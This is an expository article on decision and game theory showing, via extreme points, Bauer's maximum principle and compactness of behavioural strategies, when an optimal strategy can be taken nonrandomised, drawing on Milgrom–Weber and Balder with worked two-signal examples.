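# Can an optimal behavioural strategy always be taken nonrandomised? Extreme points and the results of Balder and of Milgrom and Weber

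## What are nonrandomised, mixed and behavioural strategies?

In decision theory and game theory, a strategy is a complete plan for what a decision-maker will do in every possible situation. A nonrandomised strategy specifies one action for each situation. A randomised strategy leaves some of the choice to chance, as when a customs officer searches one lorry in ten at random. Randomising is useful against an opponent who tries to guess the next action. The case for it is much weaker when nobody is guessing and the decision-maker wants the highest average payoff. For a large class of problems, one can prove that at least one of the best strategies is nonrandomised.

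The proof uses convex analysis, the study of sets without dents or holes and the functions defined on them. It treats strategies as points of a geometrical shape and looks for the best one at the corners. With infinitely many possible observations, both the shape and its corners must be defined with some care, and two papers on games with private information provide many of the tools. Milgrom and Weber (1985), in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, proved that such games have equilibria (combinations of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone), and gave a separate theorem for equilibria without randomisation. Balder (1988), in *Generalized Equilibrium Results for Games with Incomplete Information*, strengthened their existence result by using behavioural strategies, an older concept than distributional strategies.

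A strategy that doesn't involve chance can be preferable for practical reasons. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, considers repeated decisions in a system that moves between states. A randomised strategy requires a new random draw each time the system visits a state. This may be hard to explain to practitioners when, for example, the states are patients' health conditions and the actions are treatments, because part of the decision would depend on a random number generator.

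### Signals, actions and payoffs

In the basic problem, a single decision-maker observes a signal t, such as a test result, and then chooses a single action a. Game theorists often call the signal a type. The signal is drawn from a set T according to a known probability distribution μ, and the payoff u(a, t) depends on both the action and the signal. A strategy's expected payoff is the probability-weighted average of the payoffs it can lead to.

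A small example is enough to show all the definitions at work. There are two equally likely signals and two actions, A and B, with these payoffs:

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Signal 2 | 0 | 2 |

The table shows that the best plan is to choose A at signal 1 and B at signal 2. We are interested here in the position of that plan among all the others.

### Rules that never randomise

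A nonrandomised strategy is a rule f that assigns one action to each signal. Many authors call it pure or deterministic. (If T is infinite, f must also be measurable, a technical condition without which the expected payoff might not be defined.) The example has four such rules. Write AB for the rule "A at signal 1, B at signal 2", and likewise for the rest:

| Rule | Payoff at signal 1 | Payoff at signal 2 | Expected payoff |
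|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| AB | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| BA | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| BB | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

### Randomising after the signal

A behavioural strategy is a rule δ that assigns to each signal a probability distribution over actions. The decision-maker sees the signal and only then draws an action from the assigned distribution.

In the example two numbers describe a behavioural strategy completely: the probability p of choosing A at signal 1 and the probability q of choosing A at signal 2. Each can be anything from 0 to 1, and neither restricts the other, so the behavioural strategies fill the unit square [0,1]². At signal 1 the decision-maker expects 3p + 1(1−p) = 1 + 2p. At signal 2 the figure is 0q + 2(1−q) = 2 − 2q. Each signal has probability one half, so the expected payoff is

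U(p, q) = ½(1 + 2p) + ½(2 − 2q) = 1.5 + p − q.

This is largest when p is as large and q as small as possible, at (1, 0), where it equals 2.5. That corner of the square is the rule AB. The other three corners are the rules AA at (1, 1), BA at (0, 1) and BB at (0, 0).

A nonrandomised strategy is therefore a behavioural strategy too, namely one "with all probabilities 0 or 1", as *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026) puts it. For general sets of signals and actions, Khan, Rath and Sun (2006), in *The Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem and purification in atomless finite-action games*, make the same identification by replacing the action f(t) with the distribution that puts all its probability on f(t). They write the expected payoff as a double integral, which in the present notation is

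U(δ) = ∫ ∫ u(a, t) δ(da | t) μ(dt).

The inner integral averages over actions at a fixed signal, and the outer one averages the results over signals. When δ is nonrandomised, the inner average has a single term and the expression reduces to ∫ u(f(t), t) μ(dt). With two signals and two actions, the double integral is the sum computed above.

### Randomising before the signal

A mixed strategy selects one nonrandomised rule at random before the game starts, and the decision-maker follows that rule throughout. Under a behavioural strategy, the decision-maker instead picks each move at random when the time comes to make it. *Computational bounds on randomized algorithms for online bin stretching* (Lhomme, Catusse and Brauner, 2024) distinguishes the two in this way.

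In the example, a mixed strategy consists of four probabilities, w(AA), w(AB), w(BA) and w(BB), that add up to 1. Any three of them determine the fourth, so the mixed strategies form a three-dimensional solid, a tetrahedron with one vertex for each nonrandomised rule. Mathematicians call such a shape a simplex, and Grand-Clément uses the word for the set of probability distributions over any finite set.

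The square has two dimensions and the tetrahedron three, so different lotteries must sometimes amount to the same behaviour. To see which, add up the weights of the rules that choose A at each signal:

p = w(AA) + w(AB) and q = w(AA) + w(BA).

Tossing a fair coin between AA and BB gives p = q = ½. So does tossing a fair coin between AB and BA, or choosing each of the four rules with probability ¼. These three lotteries are different points of the tetrahedron, but they induce the same behavioural strategy, the centre of the square, and all have an expected payoff of 1.5.

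The same thing happens at every interior point of the square. Fix p and q, and let s be the weight on AA. The other weights must then be p − s on AB, q − s on BA and 1 − p − q + s on BB. Any s that keeps all four from being negative will do. If p and q both lie strictly between 0 and 1, a whole interval of values qualifies, and so infinitely many lotteries induce the one behavioural strategy. On the edges of the square only a single value of s is left. The choice of s never affects the payoff, because AB earns 1 more than AA and BB, BA earns 1 less, and s cancels from the difference between their weights:

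1.5 + (p − s) − (q − s) = 1.5 + p − q.

This is because the decision-maker receives only one signal and acts only once. The value of s determines how strongly the action at signal 1 is correlated with the action the decision-maker would have taken at signal 2, but no single run of the problem produces both actions.

When the same player may move more than once, a mixed strategy can make the player's choices depend on each other. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's course slides, *Mixed and Behavioral Strategies*, give the example of a player with two decision points, one offering A or B and the other G or H. The player puts probability 0.6 on the plan (A, G) and 0.4 on the plan (B, H). This lottery never yields the plan (B, G), whereas independent draws with the same probabilities would yield it with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium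 computation* (2026) defines a behavioural strategy as a mixed strategy whose choices at different decision points are independent. In the two-signal example, this definition requires s = pq, so the centre of the square corresponds to the lottery with equal weights on all four rules. If the player never forgets anything, every mixed strategy still has an equivalent behavioural strategy and vice versa, a result that *Game Theory* (2013) presents as Kuhn's theorem.

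Behavioural strategies also take far fewer numbers to specify than mixed strategies. With n signals and k actions there are kⁿ nonrandomised rules, so a mixed strategy takes kⁿ − 1 independent numbers, while a behavioural strategy takes n(k − 1). With ten signals and three actions, a mixed strategy takes 59,048 numbers and a behavioural strategy takes 20.

These names vary between papers. Khan and colleagues note that their "mixed strategy" is Milgrom and Weber's "behavioural strategy", and that Milgrom and Weber use "mixed" in another sense. When comparing papers, it helps to check whether the random draw comes before or after the signal.

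### Ties

In the example as it stands, the corner (1, 0) is the unique optimum, and it is nonrandomised. Any departure from it lowers the expected payoff. For instance, a decision-maker who follows AB but errs one time in ten at each signal plays (0.9, 0.1) and expects 2.3 instead of 2.5.

Now change one payoff. Let action A at signal 2 pay 2 instead of 0, so that both actions pay the same there. The expected payoff becomes

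½(1 + 2p) + ½ · 2 = 1.5 + p,

and q has dropped out. The maximum is still 2.5, but every point with p = 1 attains it, which is to say the whole edge of the square from (1, 0) to (1, 1). A decision-maker who chooses A at signal 1 and tosses a coin at signal 2 is behaving optimally, and is also randomising. The two ends of the edge are the rules AB and AA, neither of which randomises. Khan and colleagues use a more extreme case for another purpose: a payoff that equals 1 whatever the signal and the action. Every strategy is then optimal.

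The general claim is therefore that *some* optimal strategy is nonrandomised. Others may be randomised, but the decision-maker does no worse by switching from one of these to a suitable nonrandomised strategy.

### The geometry of the square

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Squares and discs are convex, but a crescent is not. The points on the segment between two behavioural strategies δ and δ′ are the weighted averages λδ + (1 − λ)δ′, with λ between 0 and 1. Each average assigns to every signal the corresponding average of the two distributions. This is also a distribution, so the average is a behavioural strategy and the set of behavioural strategies is convex. For example, the centre of the square is halfway between AB at (1, 0) and BA at (0, 1). The four nonrandomised rules alone do not form a convex set, because the points between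 them are missing.

An extreme point of a convex set is a point that is not the midpoint of two different points of the set. Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, give an equivalent definition: a point that is not a weighted average of other points in the set. The corner (1, 0) of the square is extreme. If it were the midpoint of (p, q) and (p′, q′), then p and p′ would average 1 although neither exceeds 1, so both would equal 1. Similarly, q and q′ would both equal 0, so the two points would coincide. The point (½, 0) is not extreme, because it lies halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 0). The square's only extreme points are its four corners. A disc has infinitely many, since every point on its rim is extreme, and an interval without its endpoints has none.

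A function is affine if its value at a weighted average of two points is the same weighted average of its values at those points. In symbols,

U(λδ + (1 − λ)δ′) = λU(δ) + (1 − λ)U(δ′).

In the original example, U equals 2.5 at AB, 0.5 at BA and 1.5 at the centre of the square, halfway between the two values. Expected payoff is affine because each probability enters the sum only once, multiplied by a payoff that does not depend on the strategy. Much of the literature uses "linear" to mean affine. Strictly, a linear function must also be zero at the origin, and U(0, 0) is 1.5, but the difference does not matter here. The objective would not be affine if the decision-maker enjoyed variety for its own sake and received a bonus of p(1 − p). The bonus is 0 at p = 0 and at p = 1 but ¼ at p = ½, which is more than any average of the two end values.

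Roughly, a set is compact if it is bounded and contains every point that its members close in on. The square is compact, but if the edge p = 1 is removed, it no longer is, and the original problem has no solution. With q = 0, the decision-maker gets 2.4 at p = 0.9 and 2.49 at p = 0.99, and can get as close to 2.5 as desired without reaching it. This difficulty does not arise with finitely many signals and actions, as long as every behavioural strategy is available. Grand-Clément notes, in the language of states and policies, that the randomised rules then form a compact set and the deterministic ones a finite set. With infinitely many signals, whether the set of strategies is compact depends on how closeness between strategies is defined.

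One more word is necessary, namely continuity: a small change in the strategy must produce only a small change in the payoff. A continuous affine function on a compact convex set reaches its maximum at an extreme point. *Optimal Procurement Design* (2025) cites this fact as Bauer's maximum principle and applies it in one line to a linear objective. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) reasons along the same lines about the control of random systems, where expected cost is linear on a convex set whose extreme points correspond to deterministic policies. For behavioural strategies, the argument needs four premises:

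1. The set of available strategies is compact (and not empty).
2. The set is convex, so that any average of two available strategies is itself available.
3. The objective is affine and continuous on the set.
4. No extreme point of the set randomises.

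## Why does a linear objective reach its maximum at an extreme point?

In the two-signal example, the behavioural strategy (0.8, 0.4) chooses A with probability 0.8 at signal 1 and 0.4 at signal 2. It is a weighted average of three corners of the square:

(0.8, 0.4) = 0.6 · (1, 0) + 0.2 · (1, 1) + 0.2 · (0, 1).

Because expected payoff is affine, the strategy earns the same weighted average of what the rules AB, AA and BA earn, which is 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.9. An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers being averaged, so at least one of the three rules must earn 1.9 or more, and AB does. The same reasoning works in any set whose points are all averages of extreme points.

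### Finitely many dimensions

A face of a convex set C is a nonempty convex subset F such that whenever a point of F lies strictly between two points of C, both of those points belong to F. The faces of the square are its four corners, its four edges and the square itself. An extreme point is a face with only one point.

By the Minkowski–Carathéodory theorem, every point of a compact convex set of finite dimension n is a weighted average of at most n + 1 of the set's extreme points. Simon proves this in *Extreme points and the Krein–Milman theorem* by induction on the dimension. A set of dimension 0 is a single point, so there is nothing to prove. In a set of higher dimension, a line from an extreme point e₀ through the given point x leaves the set at some point y. Since y is on the boundary, it belongs to a face of lower dimension. By the induction hypothesis, y is an average of at most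 n extreme points of that face, and these are also extreme points of the whole set. Since x lies between e₀ and y, it is an average of e₀ and those points.

The line from (1, 0) through (0.8, 0.4) leaves the square at (0.5, 1), the midpoint of the edge between (1, 1) and (0, 1). The point (0.8, 0.4) is two fifths of the way from (1, 0) to (0.5, 1), so it is a weighted average of three corners, with weight 0.6 on (1, 0) and 0.2 on each of (1, 1) and (0, 1).

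Now let x\* be a maximiser of a continuous affine function U. One exists because the set is compact. Write x\* as an average of extreme points e₀, …, eₙ with weights θ₀, …, θₙ. Then

U(x\*) = θ₀U(e₀) + … + θₙU(eₙ).

No term U(eⱼ) exceeds U(x\*), yet their average equals it. Every extreme point with a positive weight must therefore be a maximiser as well.

For behavioural strategies, the weights are a mixed strategy that induces the given behaviour. With ten signals and three actions, the behavioural strategies form a set of dimension 20, so a lottery over at most 21 of the 59,049 nonrandomised rules can reproduce any of them.

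### The Krein–Milman theorem and Bauer's principle

If the signal can be any number between 0 and 1, no finite list of probabilities describes a strategy, and finite averages of extreme points may not be enough. The difficulty already appears with a single signal and a continuum of actions. A behavioural strategy is then a probability distribution on the set of actions, say [0,1]. Simon shows that the extreme points are the point masses, which put all their probability on one action. Any other distribution gives some event a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so it is an average of two different distributions, namely its conditional distributions given that the event happens and given that it does not.

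The uniform distribution is a limit of finite averages of point masses, though it is not such an average itself. The nth average in the sequence puts probability 1/n on each of n evenly spaced actions. Convergence here means that the expected value of every continuous function converges. Peifer (2020), in *Choquet Theory*, proves that the set of all distributions on a compact space is compact under this notion of convergence.

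The Krein–Milman theorem, from 1940, generalises this observation. In a locally convex Hausdorff space, every nonempty compact convex set is the closed convex hull of its extreme points. The closed convex hull of a set of points consists of all weighted averages of finitely many of them, and the limits of these averages. A space is Hausdorff if any two different points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap, and locally convex if every neighbourhood of a point contains a convex one. The two conditions matter because together they guarantee that, for any two different points, some continuous linear function takes different values at them.

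A continuous affine objective therefore takes values at extreme points that are arbitrarily close to its maximum. This alone does not show that it reaches the maximum at an extreme point, because the extreme points may not form a closed set. Simon gives a three-dimensional example, the convex hull of a horizontal disc and a vertical segment whose midpoint lies on the disc's rim. Every other point of the rim is extreme, so the midpoint is a limit of extreme points, but it is not extreme itself.

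By Bauer's maximum principle (Border, 2019, *Extreme sets*), every upper semicontinuous convex function on a nonempty compact convex subset of a locally convex Hausdorff space has a maximiser that is an extreme point of the set. A function is convex if its value at a weighted average of two points is at most the weighted average of its values there. It is upper semicontinuous if, when points approach x, no limit of their values exceeds the value at x. A continuous affine function meets both conditions, so it reaches its maximum at an extreme point.

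### The proof for an affine objective

Let C be the compact convex set, U a continuous affine function on it, M the maximum of U, and F the set of maximisers.

*The maximisers form a nonempty closed face.* A continuous function on a compact set has a maximum, so F is not empty. Continuity also makes F closed, and affinity makes it convex. To see that it is a face, suppose that a maximiser x lies strictly between two points y and z of C, so that x = θy + (1 − θ)z with θ strictly between 0 and 1. Then

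M = θU(y) + (1 − θ)U(z).

Neither U(y) nor U(z) exceeds M, so both must equal M, and y and z belong to F.

*This face has an extreme point.* Suppose that a closed face G of F contains two different points a and b. Because the space is locally convex and Hausdorff, some continuous linear function ℓ takes different values at a and b. By the first step, the maximisers of ℓ on G form a closed face of G, which cannot contain both a and b. So every closed face with more than one point contains a smaller closed face.

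In finitely many dimensions, each such step lowers the dimension, so the process must end at a single point. In infinitely many dimensions it might never end, and compactness is needed a second time. It ensures that closed faces nested inside one another have a point in common, and their intersection is again a closed face. Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, then yields a closed face with no smaller one inside it, which must be a single point.

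*An extreme point of a face is extreme in the whole set.* Let e be an extreme point of F, and suppose that it is the midpoint of two points y and z of C. Since e belongs to F and F is a face, y and z belong to F as well. But e is extreme in F, so y = z = e. (The same reasoning shows that a face of a face is a face of the whole set, which the second step also uses when it shrinks a face repeatedly.)

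The function ℓ breaks ties among the maximisers. When both actions give a payoff of 2 at signal 2, the maximisers form the edge p = 1 of the square. Choosing the maximiser with the largest q gives the rule AA, and choosing the one with the smallest q gives AB.

If U is convex instead of affine, the equation in the first step becomes a chain of inequalities:

M = U(x) ≤ θU(y) + (1 − θ)U(z) ≤ M.

Again U(y) and U(z) must equal M, but the set of maximisers may no longer be convex. On the square, the function (p − q)² is convex and reaches its maximum of 1 only at the corners AB and BA. Border therefore uses extreme sets, which have the defining property of a face but need not be convex, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Upper semicontinuity is enough to make the set of maximisers nonempty and closed. For a concave objective, such as one with the bonus p(1 − p), the first inequality is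 reversed and the proof fails.

### Sets without enough extreme points

On a set that is not compact, a linear objective may have no maximum, as with the square without its best edge. It may also have a maximum even though the set has no extreme points. An example is the infinite vertical strip of points (x, y) with x between 0 and 1 and y any number. The objective x reaches its maximum of 1 all along the right-hand edge, but no point of the strip is extreme, because every point is the midpoint of a vertical segment in the strip.

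The strip is unbounded, but in infinitely many dimensions even a closed and bounded convex set may have no extreme points. Simon's example is the unit ball of L¹, the set of functions f on the interval (0,1) for which the integral of |f| is at most 1. If f is not zero, choose a point s that divides the integral of |f| into two equal halves. Let g equal 2f to the left of s and 0 to the right, and let h equal 0 to the left and 2f to the right. The integrals of |g| and |h| both equal the integral of |f|, so g and h belong to the ball. Since f is the midpoint of these two different functions, it is not an extreme point. The zero function is not extreme either, because it is the midpoint of f and −f for any nonzero f in the ball.

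The linear objective "integral of f" has a maximum of 1 on this ball. Every probability density attains it, and none of them is extreme. The second step of the proof fails here. For each number α below 1, the densities that vanish on (0, α) form a closed face. As α rises to 1, these faces shrink, and no density belongs to all of them. If we admit distributions without a density, the corresponding faces on [0,1] have a common member, the point mass at 1.

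Local convexity is also necessary. Border cites a 1977 construction by James Roberts of a compact convex set that has no extreme points. The set lies in L^½, a space that is not locally convex. Every point of the set maximises a constant objective, but none of these maximisers is extreme.

### An affine objective that is not continuous

For finite-dimensional intuition, the need for continuity is perhaps the most surprising condition. Let C be the set of probability distributions on [0,1], which is compact and convex. Every distribution splits into an atomic part, made up of the single points that have positive probability, and an atomless part. Let V be the mass of the atomless part:

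V(ν) = 1 − Σₓ ν({x}).

A distribution that is half a point mass at 0 and half uniform has V = ½. V is affine because the probability of each single point is affine in ν, and so is the sum of these probabilities. But V is 0 at every extreme point, since the extreme points are the point masses, and 1 at the uniform distribution. It therefore reaches its maximum, but not at an extreme point.

Dostál, Lukeš and Spurný (2006), in *Measure Convex and Measure Extremal Sets*, study this function and its maximisers, adapting an example by Gustave Choquet. The maximisers are the atomless distributions, which form a face that is not closed. For example, the uniform distributions on [0, 1/n] are all atomless, but they converge to the point mass at 0 as n grows. V equals 1 along this sequence and 0 at the limit, so it is not upper semicontinuous and Bauer's principle does not apply.

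### Why an expected payoff does not fail in this way

An affine function preserves averages of finitely many points, but it need not preserve averages of infinitely many, and V does not. Suppose we draw x uniformly from [0,1] and then use the point mass at x. Overall, this lottery produces the uniform distribution. Each point mass has V = 0, so the average of V over the lottery is 0, but V at the uniform distribution is 1.

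To state this in general, let Λ be a probability distribution over the points of C. Its barycentre is the point b at which every continuous affine function equals its own average under Λ. A function f obeys the barycentre formula if

f(b) = ∫ f(x) Λ(dx)

for every such Λ. Kalenda and Spurný (2014), in *Baire classes of affine vector-valued functions*, call these functions strongly affine. They note a result of Choquet's: an affine function obeys the formula if it is the pointwise limit of a sequence of continuous functions. After a second round of limits, the formula can fail, and V is a function of this second kind.

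Expected payoffs always satisfy the barycentre formula. Let u be a bounded measurable payoff function on [0,1], and let U(ν) = ∫ u dν. If u is continuous, then U is continuous and affine, and the formula holds by the definition of the barycentre. If the formula holds for a sequence of payoff functions with a common bound, it also holds for their pointwise limit, because we can exchange the limit and the integral. Taking such limits repeatedly, starting from the continuous functions, gives every bounded measurable u. The double integral for behavioural strategies has the same form, with the joint distribution of signal and action in place of ν.

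We can also check directly that V is not an expected payoff. If V(ν) were ∫ v dν for some function v, then v(x) would equal V at the point mass at x, which is 0. The integral would then be 0 for every distribution, but V is not 0 at the uniform distribution.

Choquet's representation theorem connects the formula with optimisation. Suppose that C is also metrizable, meaning that a distance can describe which points are close. Then every point of C is the barycentre of a probability distribution Λ that puts all its mass on the extreme points. For a function U that obeys the barycentre formula, this gives

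U(x) = ∫ U(e) Λ(de),

where e ranges over the extreme points. As in the finite case, the values being averaged cannot all lie below the average. So for every point x, some extreme point e has U(e) ≥ U(x), whether or not U is continuous.

So if an optimum exists, some extreme point is optimal. But without continuity there may be no optimum. Suppose the payoff from an action a in [0,1] is a when a < 1 and 0 when a = 1. The decision-maker can get an expected payoff as close to 1 as they like but never 1, even by randomising. Other discontinuities do not prevent an optimum. If the payoff is 1 at a = 1 and 0 everywhere else, expected payoff is upper semicontinuous, and the point mass at 1 is optimal.

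This argument does not work in general without metrizability. In *Three convex sets*, Talagrand (1983) constructed a compact convex set and an affine function on it that obeys the barycentre formula and is 0 at every extreme point but not everywhere. Dostál and Spurný (2018) explain in *The minimum principle for affine functions with the point of continuity property* that the bound from the extreme points still carries over to the whole set if an affine function that obeys this formula can be built from continuous functions by taking repeated limits of sequences.

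### Which points can be the only optimum?

By Bauer's principle, each objective has a maximiser that is an extreme point. The converse question is whether each extreme point is the unique maximiser of some objective. A point is exposed if some continuous linear function attains its maximum only there. Every exposed point is extreme, because the maximisers of a linear function form a face, and a face with only one point is an extreme point.

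An extreme point need not be exposed. Simon's example is the union of a disc of radius 1 around the origin and a rectangle that extends from the disc's horizontal diameter down to height −2. At (1, 0), the round part of the boundary joins the straight side below it smoothly. This point is extreme, but the only line that touches the set there without cutting through it is the vertical line containing that side. Any nonconstant linear objective that is largest at (1, 0) is therefore equally large along the whole side.

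Extreme points that are not exposed still matter. A region shaped like a running track, with two straight sides joined by half-circles, has four such points, at the ends of the straight sides. If the objective is largest along one straight side, the only extreme points that maximise it are the two ends of that side, and neither is exposed.

If there are finitely many signals, each with positive probability, then every nonrandomised rule is exposed, meaning that it is the unique optimum for some payoff table. In the square, these rules are the corners. Given a rule f, let the payoff be 1 if the decision-maker takes the action f(t) at signal t, and 0 otherwise. Then f has expected payoff 1, and every other behavioural strategy has a lower expected payoff. A randomised strategy is never the unique optimum, because it can be optimal only when it ties with nonrandomised ones.

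### Extreme points in economic design

In economics, the principle can show that a seller or a regulator does not need lotteries. Ryan and Ghate (2024) apply it in *Infinite-dimensional linear programming with applications to economics* to a seller who has one good and one buyer and does not know the buyer's valuation θ. A selling rule q gives the probability q(θ) that a buyer with valuation θ receives the good. The buyer will report θ truthfully only if q never decreases as θ rises. With suitable payments, the seller's expected revenue is linear in q, so some extreme point of the set of selling rules is optimal if the set is compact and revenue is continuous on it.

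An extreme selling rule takes only the values 0 and 1. Any rule q is the midpoint of q² and 2q − q², which are also selling rules because they lie between 0 and 1 and never decrease. They differ from q wherever q is strictly between 0 and 1, so a rule that takes such values is not extreme. Since an extreme rule never decreases, it must jump once from 0 to 1, at some valuation p. The seller then posts the price p and sells to anyone willing to pay it.

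Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2021), in *Extreme Points and Majorization*, found that problems about auctions, delegation and the strategic disclosure of information share a common structure. The designer chooses a nondecreasing function, subject to a limit on how variable it may be compared with a given function f. In one main case, the chosen function must have the same integral as f and be no more variable. Each extreme point then equals f outside a collection of disjoint intervals, and on each interval it is constant at the average of f there. Every such extreme point is exposed, meaning that it is the unique maximiser of some linear objective, so a designer cannot rule any of them out before knowing the objective. For the auctions they study, they also note that some optimal mechanism is nonrandomised whenever the objective is convex. Their 2026 paper, also titled *Extreme Points and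 Majorization*, gives simpler proofs and surveys extensions to further constraints and to several dimensions.

In all these applications, choosing the topology (the notion of closeness between the objects of choice) takes some care. Ryan and Ghate point out a trade-off between continuity and compactness. If fewer sequences count as convergent, more objectives are continuous, but fewer sets are compact.

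## Is the set of behavioural strategies compact?

With finitely many signals and actions, the set of behavioural strategies is compact, like the unit square in the two-signal example. With a continuum of signals, compactness depends on which sequences of strategies count as convergent. Suppose the signal is uniform on [0,1] and there are two actions, −1 and +1. A natural distance between two nonrandomised rules is the probability that they choose different actions. Under this distance, a simple sequence of rules has no convergent subsequence.

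### Rules that alternate ever faster

Let r₁ choose +1 on the first half of the interval and −1 on the second half. Let r₂ choose +1, −1, +1 and −1 on successive quarters. In general, rₙ divides [0,1] into 2ⁿ equal pieces and alternates between the two actions. Any two of these rules disagree at exactly half of the signals, because the rule with more pieces takes each value half the time wherever the other is constant. The distance between any two is therefore ½, so no subsequence converges in this distance.

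The expected payoffs do converge. If the payoff is a·t, the expected payoff is −1/4 under r₁, −1/8 under r₂, and −1/2ⁿ⁺¹ under rₙ. These values approach 0, the expected payoff from tossing a fair coin at every signal. The same happens with any other payoff that is integrable in the signal, because within every small interval of signals rₙ chooses each action about half the time when n is large. Balder (1999) uses this sequence in *New fundamentals of Young measure convergence* to show how nonrandomised rules can converge to a randomised strategy.

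No nonrandomised rule can be the limit. If some rule f were, then under the payoff a·f(t), which is 1 if the action agrees with f and −1 otherwise, the expected payoffs of the rules rₙ would tend to 1, the payoff of f. They tend instead to 0, the expected payoff of the fair coin. Allowing the action 0, the average of −1 and +1, doesn't help, because under the payoff a² every rₙ and the coin give 1, while the action 0 gives 0. The limit has to specify the whole distribution of actions at each signal.

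Other distributions arise in the same way. Balder fits 2ⁿ compressed copies of an arbitrary rule f₁ on [0,1] into the interval. As n grows, the resulting rules converge to a strategy that ignores the signal and draws the action from the distribution of f₁(t). If f₁ chooses +1 on the first 30% of the interval and −1 on the rest, the limit strategy chooses +1 with probability 0.3 and −1 with probability 0.7. If f₁(t) = t, the copies form a sawtooth, and the limit strategy draws the action uniformly from [0,1].

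So a set of strategies that contains all the nonrandomised rules must also contain randomised strategies if we want it to be compact and these expected payoffs to be continuous on it. We still need to check whether the behavioural strategies are enough, or whether their limits can be more general still.

### Strategies as joint distributions

In *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, Milgrom and Weber describe a strategy by the joint distribution of signal and action that it produces. In the two-signal example, the strategy that chooses A with probability 0.8 at signal 1 and 0.4 at signal 2 gives these joint probabilities:

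| | Action A | Action B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Signal 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The decision-maker controls how each row divides between the actions, but not the row totals, which are the probabilities of the signals. A distributional strategy is any joint distribution π on T × A whose signal marginal is μ. For a set B of signals and a set C of actions, the behavioural strategy δ produces

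π(B × C) = ∫_B δ(C | t) μ(dt).

To recover the behavioural strategy from the table, we divide each entry by its row total, which gives 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. With a continuum of signals, each signal may have probability zero, so we cannot divide and use a disintegration theorem instead. If A is a compact metric space, every distributional strategy π has a behavioural strategy δ that satisfies the equation above. Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, call such a δ a disintegration of π.

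Two disintegrations of the same π can differ only on a set of signals with probability zero. The map from behavioural to distributional strategies is therefore many-to-one, as *Constrained School Choice with Incomplete Information* (2021) points out, and it preserves expected payoffs:

U(δ) = ∫ u(a, t) π(da, dt).

It also preserves weighted averages, so both descriptions have the same convex geometry if we treat behavioural strategies that agree at almost every signal as the same strategy.

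This is harmless for a decision-maker who evaluates strategies by their expected payoff under μ. It can matter in games whose players have no common prior, that is, no single probability distribution that generates all their beliefs. Kojevnikov and Song require an equilibrium strategy in such a game to be optimal at every signal. Changing the strategy on a set of probability zero can then mean it is no longer an equilibrium strategy, so the usual equivalence between distributional and behavioural equilibria fails.

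Milgrom and Weber use weak convergence. A sequence πₙ converges weakly to π if the expected value of every bounded continuous function of (t, a) under πₙ converges to its expected value under π. The set of distributional strategies is compact in this sense if A is a compact metric space and T is a complete separable metric space. Complete means that every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space, and separable means that some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. The real line has both properties.

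For any ε > 0, the space T contains a compact set K with μ(K) ≥ 1 − ε. The set K × A is also compact, and it has probability μ(K) under every distributional strategy, because all strategies have the same signal marginal μ. One compact set therefore contains at least 1 − ε of the probability under every strategy, which means that the set of strategies is tight. By Prohorov's theorem, every sequence of strategies then has a weakly convergent subsequence.

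*The limit is again a strategy.* Let g be a bounded continuous function of the signal alone. Its expected value is ∫ g dμ under every πₙ, and therefore also under the limit. The expected values of all such g determine the distribution of the signal, so the limit has marginal μ too.

Weak convergence on this space comes from a metric, so the space is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks* (2012) applies this part of Milgrom and Weber's argument to people who learn from their neighbours in a network, and uses it to build a topology on the equilibria.

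With the signal on the horizontal axis and the action on the vertical axis, the joint distribution for the alternating rule rₙ lies on dashes along two horizontal lines, at heights +1 and −1. Each line has a dash wherever the other has a gap. As n grows, the dashes and gaps shrink, and in the limit the probability spreads evenly over both lines. Disintegrating this limit gives the fair coin at almost every signal.

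The first step requires A to be compact. If every real number is a possible action, the rules "always choose n" for n = 1, 2, 3, … have no convergent subsequence, because their probability eventually leaves every bounded set.

### Convergence without distances between signals

Weak convergence requires a notion of closeness between signals. This is natural for a number, but less so for a medical record or a written message. In *Generalized Equilibrium Results for Games with Incomplete Information*, Balder instead works with behavioural strategies directly, as transition probabilities from signals to actions. The corresponding topology is the narrow topology. A sequence δₙ converges narrowly to δ if

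∫_B ∫ c(a) δₙ(da | t) μ(dt) → ∫_B ∫ c(a) δ(da | t) μ(dt)

for every measurable set B of signals and every bounded continuous function c of the action.

Each test therefore has a factor c(a), which must be continuous, and a factor that equals 1 on B and 0 elsewhere, which need only be measurable. Balder (1999) gives the equivalent condition that, for every B with positive probability, the distribution of the action conditional on a signal in B converges weakly. Under the alternating rules, for instance, this conditional distribution approaches that of a fair coin toss for every such B.

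This definition requires only a collection of events in T and the probability measure μ, so the signals need no metric or topology. Even so, if A is a compact metric space, every sequence of behavioural strategies has a subsequence that converges narrowly to a behavioural strategy.

With two actions and a uniform signal on [0,1], we can prove this by elementary means. Let pₙ(t) be the probability of choosing +1 at signal t, and let

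Gₙ(x) = ∫₀ˣ pₙ(t) dt.

Gₙ(x) is the probability that the signal is below x and the action is +1. Since pₙ lies between 0 and 1, so does the slope of Gₙ. The rational numbers are countable, so a diagonal argument gives a subsequence along which Gₙ(x) converges for every rational x. Because the slopes are bounded, Gₙ(x) also converges along this subsequence for every other x in [0,1], and the limit G satisfies the same bounds. G is therefore the integral of its slope p, which exists at almost every point and lies between 0 and 1, so p describes a behavioural strategy. The integrals of pₙ over any interval converge to those of p, and this extends to every event because we can approximate events by finite unions of intervals.

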